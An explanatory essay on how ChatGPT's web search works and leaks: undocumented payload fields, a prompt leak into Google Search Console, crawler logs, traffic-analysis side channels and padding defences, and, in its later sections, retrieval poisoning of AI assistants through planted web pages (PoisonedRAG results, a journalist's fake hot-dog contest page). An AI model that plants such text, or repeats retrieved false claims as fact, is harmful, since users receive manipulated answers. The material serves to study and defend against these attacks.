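Even a large sample can mislead if it comes from one kind of account. Chris Green found in *What can we learn from ChatGPT Search Sources?* that `labrador` was the main source in 88.1% of the 9,946 completed runs he collected. On Mohanadasan's paid account, `bright` supplied 558 of 595 results. RESONEO's data explain much of the difference. Free accounts in instant mode drew mainly on `labrador`, and paid accounts in thinking mode drew mainly on `bright`. Someone watching only one account might have concluded in June that `bing` didn't exist, or in July that OpenAI had removed it.

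The route the data take can also change. The reply to an ordinary web request comes back on that same request, but a WebSocket is a connection that stays open so the server can send data at any time. ChatGPT had used a WebSocket for slow answers, and around late July it began using one for ordinary searches. The request carrying the user's question then returned only a token and an identifier, and the answer came through a WebSocket that had opened when the page loaded.

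The user's browser still decrypts everything that arrives this way. But an extension has to be running before the page loads, because software that starts listening later misses the connection. Reading the stored copy afterwards avoids this problem but misses the fields that exist only in the live stream.

### Products built on undocumented fields

Some companies charged subscriptions for tools that read `search_model_queries`, and in March those tools suddenly had nothing to show. Forrester argues that the companies had sold a promise they couldn't keep. OpenAI had never offered the field, priced it or promised to preserve it. He likens reading it to reading someone's mail because they left a window open. That comparison is unfair to users, since the data are sent to their own browsers, but his commercial argument doesn't depend on it.

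Reading browser traffic is free and official access often isn't, but Forrester argues that the costs come later, in urgent repairs and lost customers. He also worries that a manager who persuaded a company to buy such a tool, and then had to explain why the reports were empty, will be slow to recommend anything similar, including products with better foundations. New models appear every few weeks, and he expects that each release could break something.

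His historical examples fit the argument less well, because in all three the developers were using access that the company had officially offered. Twitter ended free access to its API in January 2023 with about 48 hours' effective notice, and well-known apps stopped working within days. Facebook bought Parse, a service that ran the back end of mobile apps, in 2013 and closed it in 2017 after a year's warning. Instagram restricted its API in 2018 and 2019. Official access normally brings version numbers and advance notice of changes, which is a real advantage over a field that disappears overnight, but it didn't save the Twitter apps.

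Forrester also argues that businesses don't need the queries, only a record of how often assistants cite them and for what kinds of question. One of Mohanadasan's captures suggests otherwise. ChatGPT looked for the prices of a company called Profound on profound.ai, a domain the company doesn't run, and found no pages. A broader search then found the correct site, and the answer cited it. A tool that counted citations would have recorded a success, because only the query showed that ChatGPT had first searched the wrong domain.

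The people who read these fields mostly deal with breakage by using methods that tolerate changes. Mohanadasan tells developers to search the whole payload for a field by name instead of following a fixed path. His free extension, FanoutFox, works this way and could read three generations of the format by late July. RESONEO's Google extension relies on markers in the page's structure that have not changed, and ignores the names used for visual styling, which keep changing. Spotlight warns on the download page for its *ChatGPT Query Fan Out Inspector* that a change to ChatGPT may break the tool, and promises a repair soon after each failure.

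Mohanadasan also keeps dated copies of what he captures and compares them after each session, which let him date the August change to within four days. Saving the raw payloads also lets a developer read them later, once the software can parse the new format.

These habits work well when a field moves but help less when its content takes a different form. In August the queries became part of a longer text instead of having their own field, so there was no field name to search for. FanoutFox's list of queries stayed empty on new conversations until Mohanadasan could write a patch. He had his children at home for the summer holidays and said it would take a little time. Google's review of updates to its extension store can add a few days. Such delays are manageable for a researcher but difficult for a company that has promised its clients a daily report. If the vendor stops sending the data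 altogether, no patch to the extension can recover it.

Users also have to place a good deal of trust in extensions, which need access to the session to find the queries. The session normally includes everything the user has typed. Mohanadasan and Backlinko both say that their extensions keep the data in the user's browser, but most users have no practical way to check this.

### Removal as a repair

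A tester who confirms that a field is gone from the payload should also look for the same information elsewhere, because several of these deletions were partial.

After `result_source` was removed, RESONEO could often still tell where a search result came from by the length of its snippet. Snippets from `labrador` stopped at about 202 characters, and those from `bright` were typically around 159. While the labels were still present, RESONEO had found that 99.9% of snippets longer than 195 characters came from `labrador`. This method will stop working if OpenAI changes how it cuts snippets, and without labels nobody can work out the new rule in the same way. Stored copies of conversations from before 21 July kept their labels.

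The product listings changed at the same time. Two fields that had held Google Shopping data now contained only the word "deprecated", which programmers use for something they are phasing out. When a user clicked on a product, the browser sent a request that still contained Google's product number in readable form, next to a new encrypted block. RESONEO concluded that OpenAI still depended on Google for part of its shopping data and had only made this harder to see.

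OpenAI has been more thorough in removing its instructions to the model. Mohanadasan found two hidden system messages in his conversations, and the name of one, `sources_and_filters_prompt`, suggests that it governs how ChatGPT chooses sources. The message was empty in both the live stream and the stored copy because OpenAI had removed the text before sending it, so an extension can't recover it. Mohanadasan knew of the instructions only from the message's name. He thought he could see their effect in queries that ended with "official", which occurred 17 times in his sample, though a model might pick up that habit in training.

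It is mostly unclear why these data disappeared. Forrester didn't know whether OpenAI hid the queries deliberately in March or lost them in a redesign. A redesign seems quite possible, since OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced better results from web search, and the model's search commands changed format in the same release. The August change looks even less like concealment, because OpenAI left the queries readable and added detail to them.

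The July deletions are more suspicious because they removed the names of scraping suppliers and traces of Google's data. RESONEO points out that they came two days after the dismissal of Google's complaint against SerpApi, a company that sells scraped search results, but claims only that the dates coincide. The timing is weak evidence, since a ruling in favour of a scraping company would seem to give OpenAI less reason to hide its suppliers.

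If OpenAI wanted to hide the queries, it could keep the text of the tool call on its own servers, as Google appears to do with its fan-out queries. No parser could get around that. The change would protect OpenAI's methods but hardly any users, because the queries are sent only to the person who asked the question. That person would lose the chance to notice that ChatGPT had searched the wrong website.

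## Searches exposed to websites and network observers

The queries in ChatGPT's payload go only to the person who asked the question, but the search provider, the websites the search reaches and the operator of the user's network, such as a café, each see part of the exchange and have to infer the rest.

### ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console

Search providers are supposed to receive the model's rewritten query instead of the user's message. In 2025 that rewriting apparently failed, and the owners of unrelated websites received what looked like other people's ChatGPT prompts.

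Google Search Console shows website owners which Google searches their pages appeared in. In September 2025, according to TechSpot, some owners began to find entries that read like messages to a chatbot, often about personal or work problems. Jason Packer, founder of the analytics firm Quantable, counted 200 in his own reports. heise's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console* adds that they all began with a ChatGPT web address.

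Packer and Slobodan Manić, a web-optimisation consultant, spent weeks trying to reproduce the problem. They found a version of ChatGPT's interface with a setting, `hints=search`, that made it run a search for nearly every message. They think a bug in the prompt box also put the page's address in front of the user's text, and that ChatGPT sent the whole string to Google. Google split the address into the words "openai", "index" and "chatgpt", and returned pages that ranked well for them. The owners of those pages then saw the full string in their reports. This would explain how a stranger's personal message reached an analytics consultant whose site had nothing to do with it.

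OpenAI told the news site Ars Technica it had fixed an error that temporarily affected how a small number of search queries were routed. It didn't say how many queries were affected or what it had changed. According to BGR's *A Glitch Caused ChatGPT To Leak Prompts In Unexpected Places*, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied that ChatGPT was scraping Google.

The entries existed, and OpenAI admits to a routing error, but the explanation of how that error produced the entries comes from Packer and Manić. Packer revised it after OpenAI's statement and now suspects the fault lies in the layer that should have condensed each prompt into a few search terms. He also said he wasn't completely certain the entries were ChatGPT prompts, though it is hard to think of another source for 200 chatbot-like messages that all start with ChatGPT's address.

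The scraping theory rests on Packer's argument that queries sent through an API or a private channel wouldn't appear in Search Console. Some independent evidence supports the theory. Search Engine Land describes a test in which Backlinko invented a word, published a page about it and let only Google's crawler read the page. ChatGPT Plus could then explain the word, but the free version couldn't. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Using SerpApi To Scrape Google Search Results* (2025) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI bought some of its Google results from SerpApi. If a supplier like that handled the leaked searches, it would have seen the prompts too. But this evidence doesn't establish which route those 200 entries took.

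This leak worked differently from the shared chats that turned up in Google, though news reports often mention the two together. When a user shares a chat, the vendor puts the conversation on a public page, which a search engine may index. The developer Simon Willison (2023) noted that shared chats from Google's chatbot, Bard, were indexed in September 2023 because their pages lacked the "noindex" instruction, which tells search engines to leave a page out. OpenAI briefly let users make shared chats discoverable by search engines, and Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had left shared Grok chats open to search engines, seemingly without the users' knowledge. A vendor can take such pages down. In the Search Console case, as Packer told Ars Technica, "Nobody clicked 'share,'" and users had no way to remove their words from the site owners' reports.

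Outsiders would have difficulty testing OpenAI's fix. If entries with the ChatGPT address stop appearing, that shows only that OpenAI no longer attaches the address. Without the address, a leaked prompt would go to the owners of pages on the prompt's subject, and to them it would look like any other long search. Packer and Manić said they didn't know whether the fix covered every kind of leak.

Chris Long later described this ambiguity in Search Engine Land's *How to see AI search prompts inside Google Search Console*. He filtered several sites' reports for queries of ten words or more and found many that read like prompts. He thought most of them probably came from Google's AI Mode, but accepted that people might be typing longer searches into Google. According to Practical Ecommerce, when a search specialist asked why her reports contained queries such as "yes" and "yes, pricing", Google's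 John Mueller replied that they were follow-up messages from AI Mode users. Site owners therefore receive some conversational text even when nothing has gone wrong.

### What a website's log shows

A web server normally records the time of each request, the page requested, the visitor's IP address and the user agent, a label the visiting software uses to identify itself. OpenAI's crawlers use three main labels: GPTBot for collecting training data, OAI-SearchBot for building a search index, and ChatGPT-User for fetching pages on a user's behalf.

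RESONEO set up a honeypot, a bait page whose owner watches who visits, to check which of OpenAI's crawlers opens pages during a conversation. When ChatGPT browsed after a search, the visitor was ChatGPT-User, not OAI-SearchBot, Olivier de Segonzac reports in Search Engine Land. Botify, which analyses server logs, instead associates OAI-SearchBot with ChatGPT's searches. The two accounts are partly compatible, since OAI-SearchBot may have indexed a page long before anyone asks about it, but the honeypot is better evidence of which crawler opens the page during the conversation. Server logs can still be confusing because some prompts bring two or all three crawlers to a site, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Updates Its ChatGPT Crawler* (2025).

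If the Bristol shop's log shows that ChatGPT-User fetched its page on a bedroom dehumidifier at 19:42, the owner can infer that somebody probably asked about one around then. The log doesn't contain the question, and the IP address belongs to the computer that fetched the page for the user. A page about a rare illness or a single postcode would reveal more about the user. Even then, the visit may not have come from an ordinary search, because OpenAI also uses ChatGPT-User for requests from custom GPTs.

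A missing visit is even harder to interpret. In July 2026, RESONEO counted 58,000 addresses that ChatGPT retrieved and only 760 pages that it opened, all in thinking mode. For the rest, ChatGPT had only the search result entries. Most sites in its search results would therefore have no visit in their logs. This helps the user's privacy, but a site owner can't tell from the logs whether ChatGPT used the page.

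Botify found that ChatGPT-User visits had fallen sharply since December 2025, and suggested that ChatGPT was losing users. Other figures make this doubtful. TechSpot put ChatGPT's weekly users at roughly 700 million when it covered the Search Console leak, and Search Engine Land gave 900 million the following spring. Search Engine Land also reports that ChatGPT-User visits settled at a lower level after OpenAI changed the default model in March 2026. ChatGPT may have been opening fewer pages per question, although the March change can't explain the earlier decline.

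Site owners can't rely on user agents alone, because any program can send any user agent. When Willison had ChatGPT's browsing agent visit his site, its user agent looked like that of an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. The request also named ChatGPT's website as its signer and carried a cryptographic signature, which a site can check.

A website may still be able to recognize an agent that doesn't sign its requests by its behavior. For *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) had seven browsing agents and some human users book flights, shop and post in a forum on a specially built site. Technical details of the browser were little help when several agents shared them, but typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from one another. Wang's classifier detected all seven agents, while the bot detection system of Cloudflare, a large network company, detected only one. Such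 a classifier identifies the software, not its user, but a site could use it to treat people who use agents differently from other visitors.

### Guessing a topic from encrypted traffic

The café's operator can still measure the size of each encrypted message. With the encryption that websites normally use, a message grows by only a small constant, C:

size(encrypted message) = size(original message) + C

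A model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many vendors send each token as soon as it is ready so the user can start reading. An observer on the network therefore sees a long series of sizes and pauses instead of the size of one long message, which wouldn't reveal much.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether the sizes and timings of encrypted responses reveal the topic of a question. The two Microsoft researchers used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering responses from their sizes and timings, and tested them on 20 versions of the question held out of training.

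McDonald and Bar Or scored each attack by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the attack flags. A perfect attack scores 100%, and they put random guessing at 50%. The best attack scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. (They write 98%, but only 13 models in their table reach that.) It scored between 82% and 84% on Google's models, and its lowest score was 71%, on one of Amazon's.

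Real observers would face a harder problem because very few conversations are about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one. They estimated that, for 17 models, an attacker could identify a fifth of the relevant conversations with 100% precision.

Even a low rate of false alarms would sharply reduce that figure. If an internet provider watches 100,000 unrelated conversations and ten about money laundering, and catches two of the ten with no false alarms, its precision is 100%. If it also wrongly flags one in 2,300 of the unrelated conversations, it gets about 43 false alarms, and its precision drops below 5%. Several of the paper's projections fall from 100% to about 10% when the attacker tries to catch half the relevant conversations. A single false alarm among some 2,300 test questions would produce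 that drop, so "100%" seems to mean that a fairly small test had no false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or recommend a conservative reading.

The tests also covered only one topic, with single questions. Longer conversations might give an attacker more information, and the attacks did improve with more training data. However, ordinary network traffic is messier than the traffic in the tests. It seems that the leak is real but that nobody yet knows how well attackers could use it for mass surveillance.

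Later work targets other information. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes training a classifier to recognise, from encrypted traffic, which AI agent a person is using, then inferring personal attributes from the mix of agents they use over time. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) includes an attack that identifies the answering model with 93.2% accuracy. Rewriting the prompts without changing the task reduced the accuracy to 69.5%.

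### Padding and batching

The obvious repair is to hide the size of each message by adding filler, which engineers call padding. Suppose a model can give one of two answers, and the vendor sends each as a single message with 30 bytes of overhead:

| Answer | Characters | Size without padding | Size when padded to 64 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it is." | 11 | 41 bytes | 94 bytes |
| "No, not in this country." | 24 | 54 bytes | 94 bytes |

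Padding makes both messages 94 bytes long, so an observer who knows the two possible answers can no longer tell them apart by size. The vendor has to send 128 characters in total instead of 35. An answer of 70 characters would need a second block and stand out again, unless the vendor chose a larger block and sent even more filler.

Vendors have generally chosen random padding, which adds less data but gives weaker protection. Suppose the vendor adds between 0 and 20 characters at random. The "yes" message is now between 41 and 61 bytes, and the "no" message between 54 and 74. A message of 57 bytes could be either, but one of 45 bytes must be "yes". A long answer gives the observer hundreds of padded tokens, and much of the randomness averages out.

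Cloudflare introduced random padding in March 2024, after Roy Weiss and colleagues showed that token lengths could be enough to reconstruct plausible sentences. McDonald and Bar Or began warning vendors about their own attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add random-length text to each streamed piece of a response. Other vendors declined to make changes or never replied.

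McDonald and Bar Or also measured how much the repairs helped. The table gives their results for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was vulnerable and the repairs worked poorly on it.

| Repair | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Batching, or sending five tokens together | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives later and in bursts |
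| Adding dummy messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

The padding result comes from live responses on Microsoft's service, with padding switched on and off. McDonald and Bar Or simulated the other two fixes on traffic they had already recorded.

Batching worked much better in simulations of most of the other models. It isn't reliable by itself, though, since Gemini 2.5 Pro already sent about 18 tokens at a time and the attack still scored 84%. A vendor could send the whole answer at once, but users would have to wait for it, and an observer would still learn its total length. Dummy messages also had uneven results. They cut the score of one size-based attack on Grok 3 mini from 90% to 72% but did nothing to stop the same attack on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

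McDonald and Bar Or think that padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, even though the attack still scored 92.9% with padding in place. Their figures support this for mass surveillance. In their main test, the same Microsoft model had a similar score without padding, and the projected precision was only 2.3% when the attacker tried to catch a tenth of the relevant conversations. Someone who already suspects a particular person can use a much less accurate classifier, because relevant conversations make up a larger share of what they watch.

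Random padding also leaves the pauses between messages unchanged. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* concludes that a defence has to reshape sizes, timing and bursts together, because an attacker can combine them. Padding every message to the same size and sending them at a constant rate would come close to this, but it would slow answers and add a lot of wasted traffic.

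### The sites a research agent visits

When ChatGPT opens a page, OpenAI's servers make the visit, so the operator of a café's Wi-Fi sees only traffic to and from OpenAI. A research agent plans a series of searches, opens dozens of sites and writes a report. People often run one on their own computer to keep sensitive questions away from a vendor, but their own network connection then carries every visit. Although the pages are encrypted, the network's operator can usually see the names of the websites.

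Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, tried to work out the user's prompt from those names. They took research tasks from public collections and recorded the sites the agents visited, typically 70 to 140 per task. They then gave GPT-4o five site lists with their prompts and asked it to reconstruct the prompt for a new list.

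GPT-4 graded the reconstructions from 0 to 1. For the agent that leaked most, they averaged 0.77 for matching the original prompt's purpose, but only 0.52 for concerning the same specific things. An internet provider might therefore learn that somebody was comparing treatments for depression, but not which drug they had asked about. The paper summarises its results as recovering over 73% of the prompts' "functional and domain knowledge", but that figure is an average similarity score, not the share of prompts recovered. Each collection had only 20 test prompts, and on another collection the score for purpose was 0.59.

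Watching for longer reveals more about the person. Jeong and colleagues simulated a week of research by fictional users from an existing dataset, which describes each user by 32 traits. After three sessions, the attack usually inferred 6 to 10 traits with a similarity score above 0.7. After seven, it typically inferred 12 to 14, and as many as 19 for some users. Some of these inferences are less impressive than their scores suggest. Veteran status scored 0.90, for example, but guessing "no" every time would also do well because most people aren't veterans.

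Decoy traffic is one possible defence. The agent researches a false question alongside the real one, so the observer sees a mixture of sites. One decoy lowered the score for purpose from 0.77 to 0.61. Five lowered it to 0.57, but the agent then has to do six research jobs to produce one report. The decoys made inferences about work traits noticeably less accurate but didn't affect those about behaviour.

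Visiting fewer sites takes fewer resources than adding decoys. When Jeong and colleagues kept only 10% of the sites, the score for purpose fell to 0.61, about the same as with one decoy, and a language model rated the resulting reports almost as highly as before. Smaller cuts achieved very little, and the score was still 0.77 with 40% of the sites left. Keeping only 2% lowered the score to 0.35 but made the reports worse.

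The attack assumes that the user hasn't encrypted lookups of website names and doesn't use a VPN, a service that carries all the user's traffic through another company's servers. Jeong and colleagues consider network-level protection such as a VPN the only robust safeguard. With a VPN, the café's operator would see one encrypted connection instead of a list of sites. But the VPN company could see the list, and the paper includes VPN providers among its possible attackers. A VPN also doesn't remove the patterns in packet sizes and timing, which researchers have used to identify websites even through VPNs.

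## Changing what the assistant retrieves

A café's network operator may learn what somebody is researching, but encryption prevents the operator from altering the answer. Users can alter their own answers by steering the assistant's searches, and anyone who publishes a web page may alter the answers that other people get.

### How users steer a search

Users can steer what an assistant retrieves without any special knowledge. If someone asks ChatGPT to check a dehumidifier's noise level on the manufacturer's website, the model can restrict its search to that site. Naming products has a similar effect. Mohanadasan found that ChatGPT copied the brands in a user's question into its search queries. So a user who asks about three dehumidifiers will mostly get research on those three, even if a fourth is quieter.

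The wording also affects whether ChatGPT searches at all. In Mohanadasan's captures, it answered requests for definitions and how-to questions from its training, so asking how a dehumidifier works probably wouldn't trigger a search. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* reports that only 14.4% of 66.6 million responses from the free, logged-out version of ChatGPT involved a web search. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing data, collected the responses in August and September 2026 and notes that paid and reasoning models search more.

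Some users write the search in the tool's own format. In March, RESONEO published commands for ChatGPT to search one website, open the first two results and summarise each page. According to Search Engine Land, site owners could use these commands to check which of their pages ChatGPT could reach and what it extracted. OpenAI has since changed the format, so the commands may no longer match it. This hardly matters, because users can describe the same task in plain English.

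OpenAI would also gain little by blocking the commands. Someone who asks an assistant to check a hospital's website is using it as intended, and the request affects only that person's answer. OpenAI does need to limit how many searches a user can run and which addresses the tool can open, but it can enforce those limits in the search tool itself, however the user words the request.

### Two conditions for a planted text

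Marketers write pages for assistants to retrieve and call this generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Much of it is harmless. For example, a shop that moves its opening hours to the top of a page helps its human readers too. Poisoning also gets assistants to retrieve pages, but uses them to spread false or misleading claims.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted text has to meet. The search must return it among the top k results, where k is the number of texts that the model receives. The model must then give the attacker's answer after reading it. The chance of success is therefore a product:

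P(answer changes) = P(text is retrieved) × P(answer changes if text is retrieved)

Suppose a dehumidifier company publishes a page that falsely calls a rival's machine noisy. If the page reaches the model in 60% of relevant searches, and the model repeats the claim in half of those cases, the attack succeeds in 30% of searches. A better ranking system might halve the chance of retrieval, which would reduce the success rate to 15%. Training the model to be more careful with unsupported claims might instead halve how often it repeats the claim, which would also reduce the rate to 15%. Doing both would reduce it to 7.5%.

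The vendor can start with whichever improvement is cheaper, but neither makes the attack pointless. If 10,000 people ask about the rival's machine, an attack with a success rate of 0.15 still misleads 1,500 of them, and the attacker only has to write one page. The two probabilities may also affect each other. A stricter ranking system lets through fewer planted texts, but those that remain come from better-regarded sites, and the model may be more likely to repeat them.

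The example assumes that the assistant searches. At Ahrefs' search rate of 14.4%, the original 30% would fall to about 4% of all answers, although shopping questions probably trigger more searches than average.

Zou and colleagues tested their attack on three public collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. For each collection, they picked 100 questions with short factual answers, chose a wrong answer to each and planted five texts per question. The search program passed the five best matches to the model. In the harder version of the test, the attacker couldn't read the collection, use the search program or question the model. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system still gave the chosen wrong answer to 91% to 99% of the questions.

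Each planted text combined wording close to the question with a passage that stated the false answer as fact. Zou and colleagues compared these texts with ones that had only one of these two parts. The table shows their results on Natural Questions, a collection drawn from Wikipedia.

| Content of the planted texts | Planted share of the texts the model received | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
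| Text optimised to steer the model, with no regard for the search | 0% | 2% |
| The false claim alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question and the false claim | 96% | 97% |

A text that only repeats the question gets retrieved but contains no false claim for the model to pass on. The optimised text never reached the model. The plain false claim did surprisingly well, because a passage about a subject tends to resemble questions about it. On another collection, HotpotQA, the plain false claim changed every answer. A person could therefore poison a system like this without knowing any attack technique, just by writing something false and relevant.

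The set-up favoured the attacker, because the context held only five texts and the five planted ones nearly filled it. When Zou and colleagues passed 50 texts to the model instead, success on HotpotQA fell to between 41% and 43%, which is still high given that planted texts made up only a tenth of the material. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack called CorruptRAG, which plants only one text per question and reportedly outperformed earlier attacks on several collections, so an attacker may not need to outnumber the truthful sources.

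### From a test collection to the open web

In these experiments the researchers put their texts straight into the collection, and the search program ranked texts only by how closely they matched the question. A page on the open web has to get into a search engine's index, get past its spam filters and outrank pages whose reputations may have built up over years. Zou and colleagues also tested a copy of Wikipedia with 21 million texts, and the attack worked about as well. But they added the planted texts to the copy themselves, so the test doesn't show whether Wikipedia's editors would have left them there.

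Assistants also write their own queries, so a planted page can't simply match the user's words. Zou and colleagues tested a similar step as a defence. They had GPT-4 reword each question before the search, and the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%.

In some ways the web is easier for an attacker, who can pick a subject that few people have written about, publish on several sites, and ask the assistant as often as they like to see whether the pages have worked.

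BBC reporter Thomas Germain tried this in February 2026. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had posted an article on his own little-visited website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a supposed contest in South Dakota. The work took 20 minutes, he writes in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, and both products then named him the champion. They were repeating the claim by the next day, according to *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи*, Dnes.bg's Bulgarian account of the BBC's reporting.

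Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that search interest in the subject was a flat line. Germain's page had no rivals in the search results, and no other page contradicted it. The probability that a model would retrieve the page and the probability that it would then repeat the page's claim were therefore probably both close to 1. A page about the best dehumidifier wouldn't have these advantages.

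Companies use the method on more competitive subjects. CleanTechnica (2026) quotes a speaker describing the usual approach, in which a shoe company publishes a list of the year's best waterproof shoes, puts itself first and fills the next five places with other brands. The speaker thought both Google and ChatGPT would probably cite such a page. According to Dnes.bg, the BBC also found people using the method to play down health concerns about supplements and to influence Google's AI answers about retirement finances. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often the method works.

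Lily Ray, a search consultant quoted by Dnes.bg, attributes the exposure of AI search to how few sources it uses. Google used to show ten links, which users compared, whereas an AI answer often relies on a single page. A ranking system good enough for a list of links may not be good enough to choose that page. When ChatGPT's search was new, the security researcher Karsten Nohl told The Guardian (2024) that it was exposed because OpenAI lacked Google's long experience of fighting search spam. Ray's explanation is more convincing, because Germain's test fooled Google too.

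Product recommendations are harder still to change, because ChatGPT often puts brand names into its first query, before it has retrieved anything. In 57 of Mohanadasan's conversations, brands that ChatGPT named in its own queries reached the answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands whose pages it merely retrieved. He concludes that being named is worth about 33 times as much as being retrieved. The figures don't establish that, since a model that associates a brand with a product is likely to put it in both the query and the answer. They also come from one account, used mostly for questions about software.

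Still, they suggest that one planted page will rarely get an unknown brand recommended. Lying about a brand already on the shortlist looks easier. Search Engine Land's claim that ChatGPT won't even consider a brand missing from its training is too strong, because 2.1% isn't zero, and when Mohanadasan repeated a question about web hosting, ChatGPT replaced all the companies in its query with a review site.

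### Making planted text less effective

Vendors can rank sources by reputation as well as relevance, which makes less reputable sources less likely to be retrieved. ChatGPT's citations have moved in that direction. Search Engine Journal reports that in Ahrefs data, PubMed, a database of medical research, rose from 64th to fourth among the sites ChatGPT cited most in the United States between March and September 2026, while WebMD, which explains such research to the public, fell from 18th to 79th. Ahrefs had added new questions to its sample over those months, but the sites in its chart moved in the same direction when it compared only the roughly 25,000 questions that appeared in both months.

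Ahrefs thinks ChatGPT prefers original sources to sites that summarise them. This would make ChatGPT less likely to retrieve a stranger's fake list, but a manufacturer is the original source for claims about its own machine. Of the searches that ChatGPT restricted to one of the roughly 160 sites it searched most often, 75.9% went to company websites. A company's website is a sensible place to check a price, but an independent test would be a better source on whether a dehumidifier keeps people awake.

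Search companies can also remove the planted pages. In May 2026 Google reworded its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI Overviews and AI Mode. Rambler's *Google ужесточил правила против манипуляций в ИИ-поиске* says that offending sites can lose their ranking or disappear from the results. According to Dnes.bg, Google called the change a clarification of existing practice, and people were still using the same techniques afterwards.

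*Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on how hard it is to enforce such a policy at the source. One difficulty is that a dishonest list of waterproof shoes can look the same as an honest one. In September, *Google Has Deployed A New AI Spam Detector Called SAFE* (Montti, 2026) described a new Google system for detecting AI-generated spam. The system may help against sites that publish thousands of machine-written pages, but a person can write a false page by hand, as Germain did.

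Zou and colleagues had little success with filters that judged the text alone. They tried filtering by perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text and is often high for garbled writing. Their planted texts were fluent, so a filter strict enough to catch most of them also flagged many genuine ones. Deleting exact duplicates made no difference, because GPT-4 had worded each text differently.

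An assistant could reduce the chance of repeating a false claim it has retrieved by requiring several sources to support it. This would have stopped Germain's joke when his article was the only evidence. The sources have to be independent, though. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting a false claim accepted through each of two unrelated sites, the chance of succeeding at both is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%. If the attacker owns both sites, or one site copies the other, the second adds almost no protection. Zou and colleagues found that planting more texts raised the success rate even when the model received a large number of results. Strict corroboration would also suppress true claims that only one source has reported, such as what a local shop has in stock.

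The attack still succeeded between 70% and 87% of the time against two RAG designs that evaluate the retrieved text before relying on it. The planted texts were relevant to the questions, and checking relevance doesn't reveal whether a text is true.

Maximum page ages, such as the 30 days that ChatGPT seems to apply to software prices, are probably less useful than they seem, because a new spam page meets any such limit. Mohanadasan suggests that the much longer limits on Reddit searches, of one to ten years, might dilute recent manipulation with older threads, but they would still admit new spam. A minimum age would work better against pages like Germain's, which took effect within a day, but it would also exclude recent news.

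ChatGPT can also restrict a search to sites it already associates with the subject. A stranger's page on another site can't appear in that search, although it may appear in a broader one. The model usually supplies the site's address from memory and sometimes gets it wrong, as it did when searching for Profound's prices. Someone who bought the wrong address could get their own pages into searches meant for the real company's site. The restriction also doesn't control who writes on a site, so a stranger's post could still appear if the site is a forum where anyone can post.

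### Reddit in August 2026

Reddit is such a forum, and ChatGPT used to cite it heavily. According to Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained*, Promptwatch found that Reddit's share of the citations in ChatGPT's searches fell from 3.83% for 18 July to 7 August to 0.52% for 14 to 17 August.

Some news sites blamed Reddit's falling share of citations on another change that Promptwatch had recorded. On 8 August, the share of ChatGPT's queries that were restricted to a single site jumped from 0.37% to 16.8%. *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale* (Willison, 2026) links the jump to an update of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI had announced two days earlier, promising more reliable facts. But the dates don't quite fit, because Reddit's share slipped from just under 4% to about 2.5% on 8 August and fell more steeply six days later. Promptwatch had no explanation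 for the second fall and, as Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports, couldn't rule out a fault in its own data collection.

A fault is unlikely to account for the whole drop, because Ahrefs measured a large decline too. Reddit appeared in 19.1% of ChatGPT's answers in the United States in March and 2.3% in September. Wikipedia also fell, from 14.1% to 2.9%. The change was mostly confined to ChatGPT. Promptwatch found smaller falls in Google's products, 31% in AI Mode and 11% in AI Overviews. Meltwater's *AI Search Visibility Report* (2026), which covers eight AI platforms, shows Reddit's total citations down by only 1% from July to August.

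Fighting spam is a plausible motive. Caspari's *Reddit & AI Visibility und die aktuelle Bedeutung für Marken & Händler* describes how material meant to flatter brands has spread through Reddit's communities. Reddit says it detects about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day and removes almost two million manipulated votes. Mohanadasan suggests that OpenAI may want to discourage marketers by making Reddit look less valuable, though he presents this as a guess.

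If that was the aim, cutting citations is a weak defence. In the conversation where ChatGPT retrieved 84 Reddit threads and cited none, it had searched for opinions about six products it had already chosen. A planted comment in one of those threads could still have influenced the answer, and the user would have been less likely to notice. Retrieving pages without citing them isn't new. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Often Retrieves But Rarely Cites Reddit Pages, Data Shows* describes an earlier Ahrefs study of 1.4 million prompts, in which ChatGPT cited only 1.93% of the pages it received through a dedicated Reddit source.

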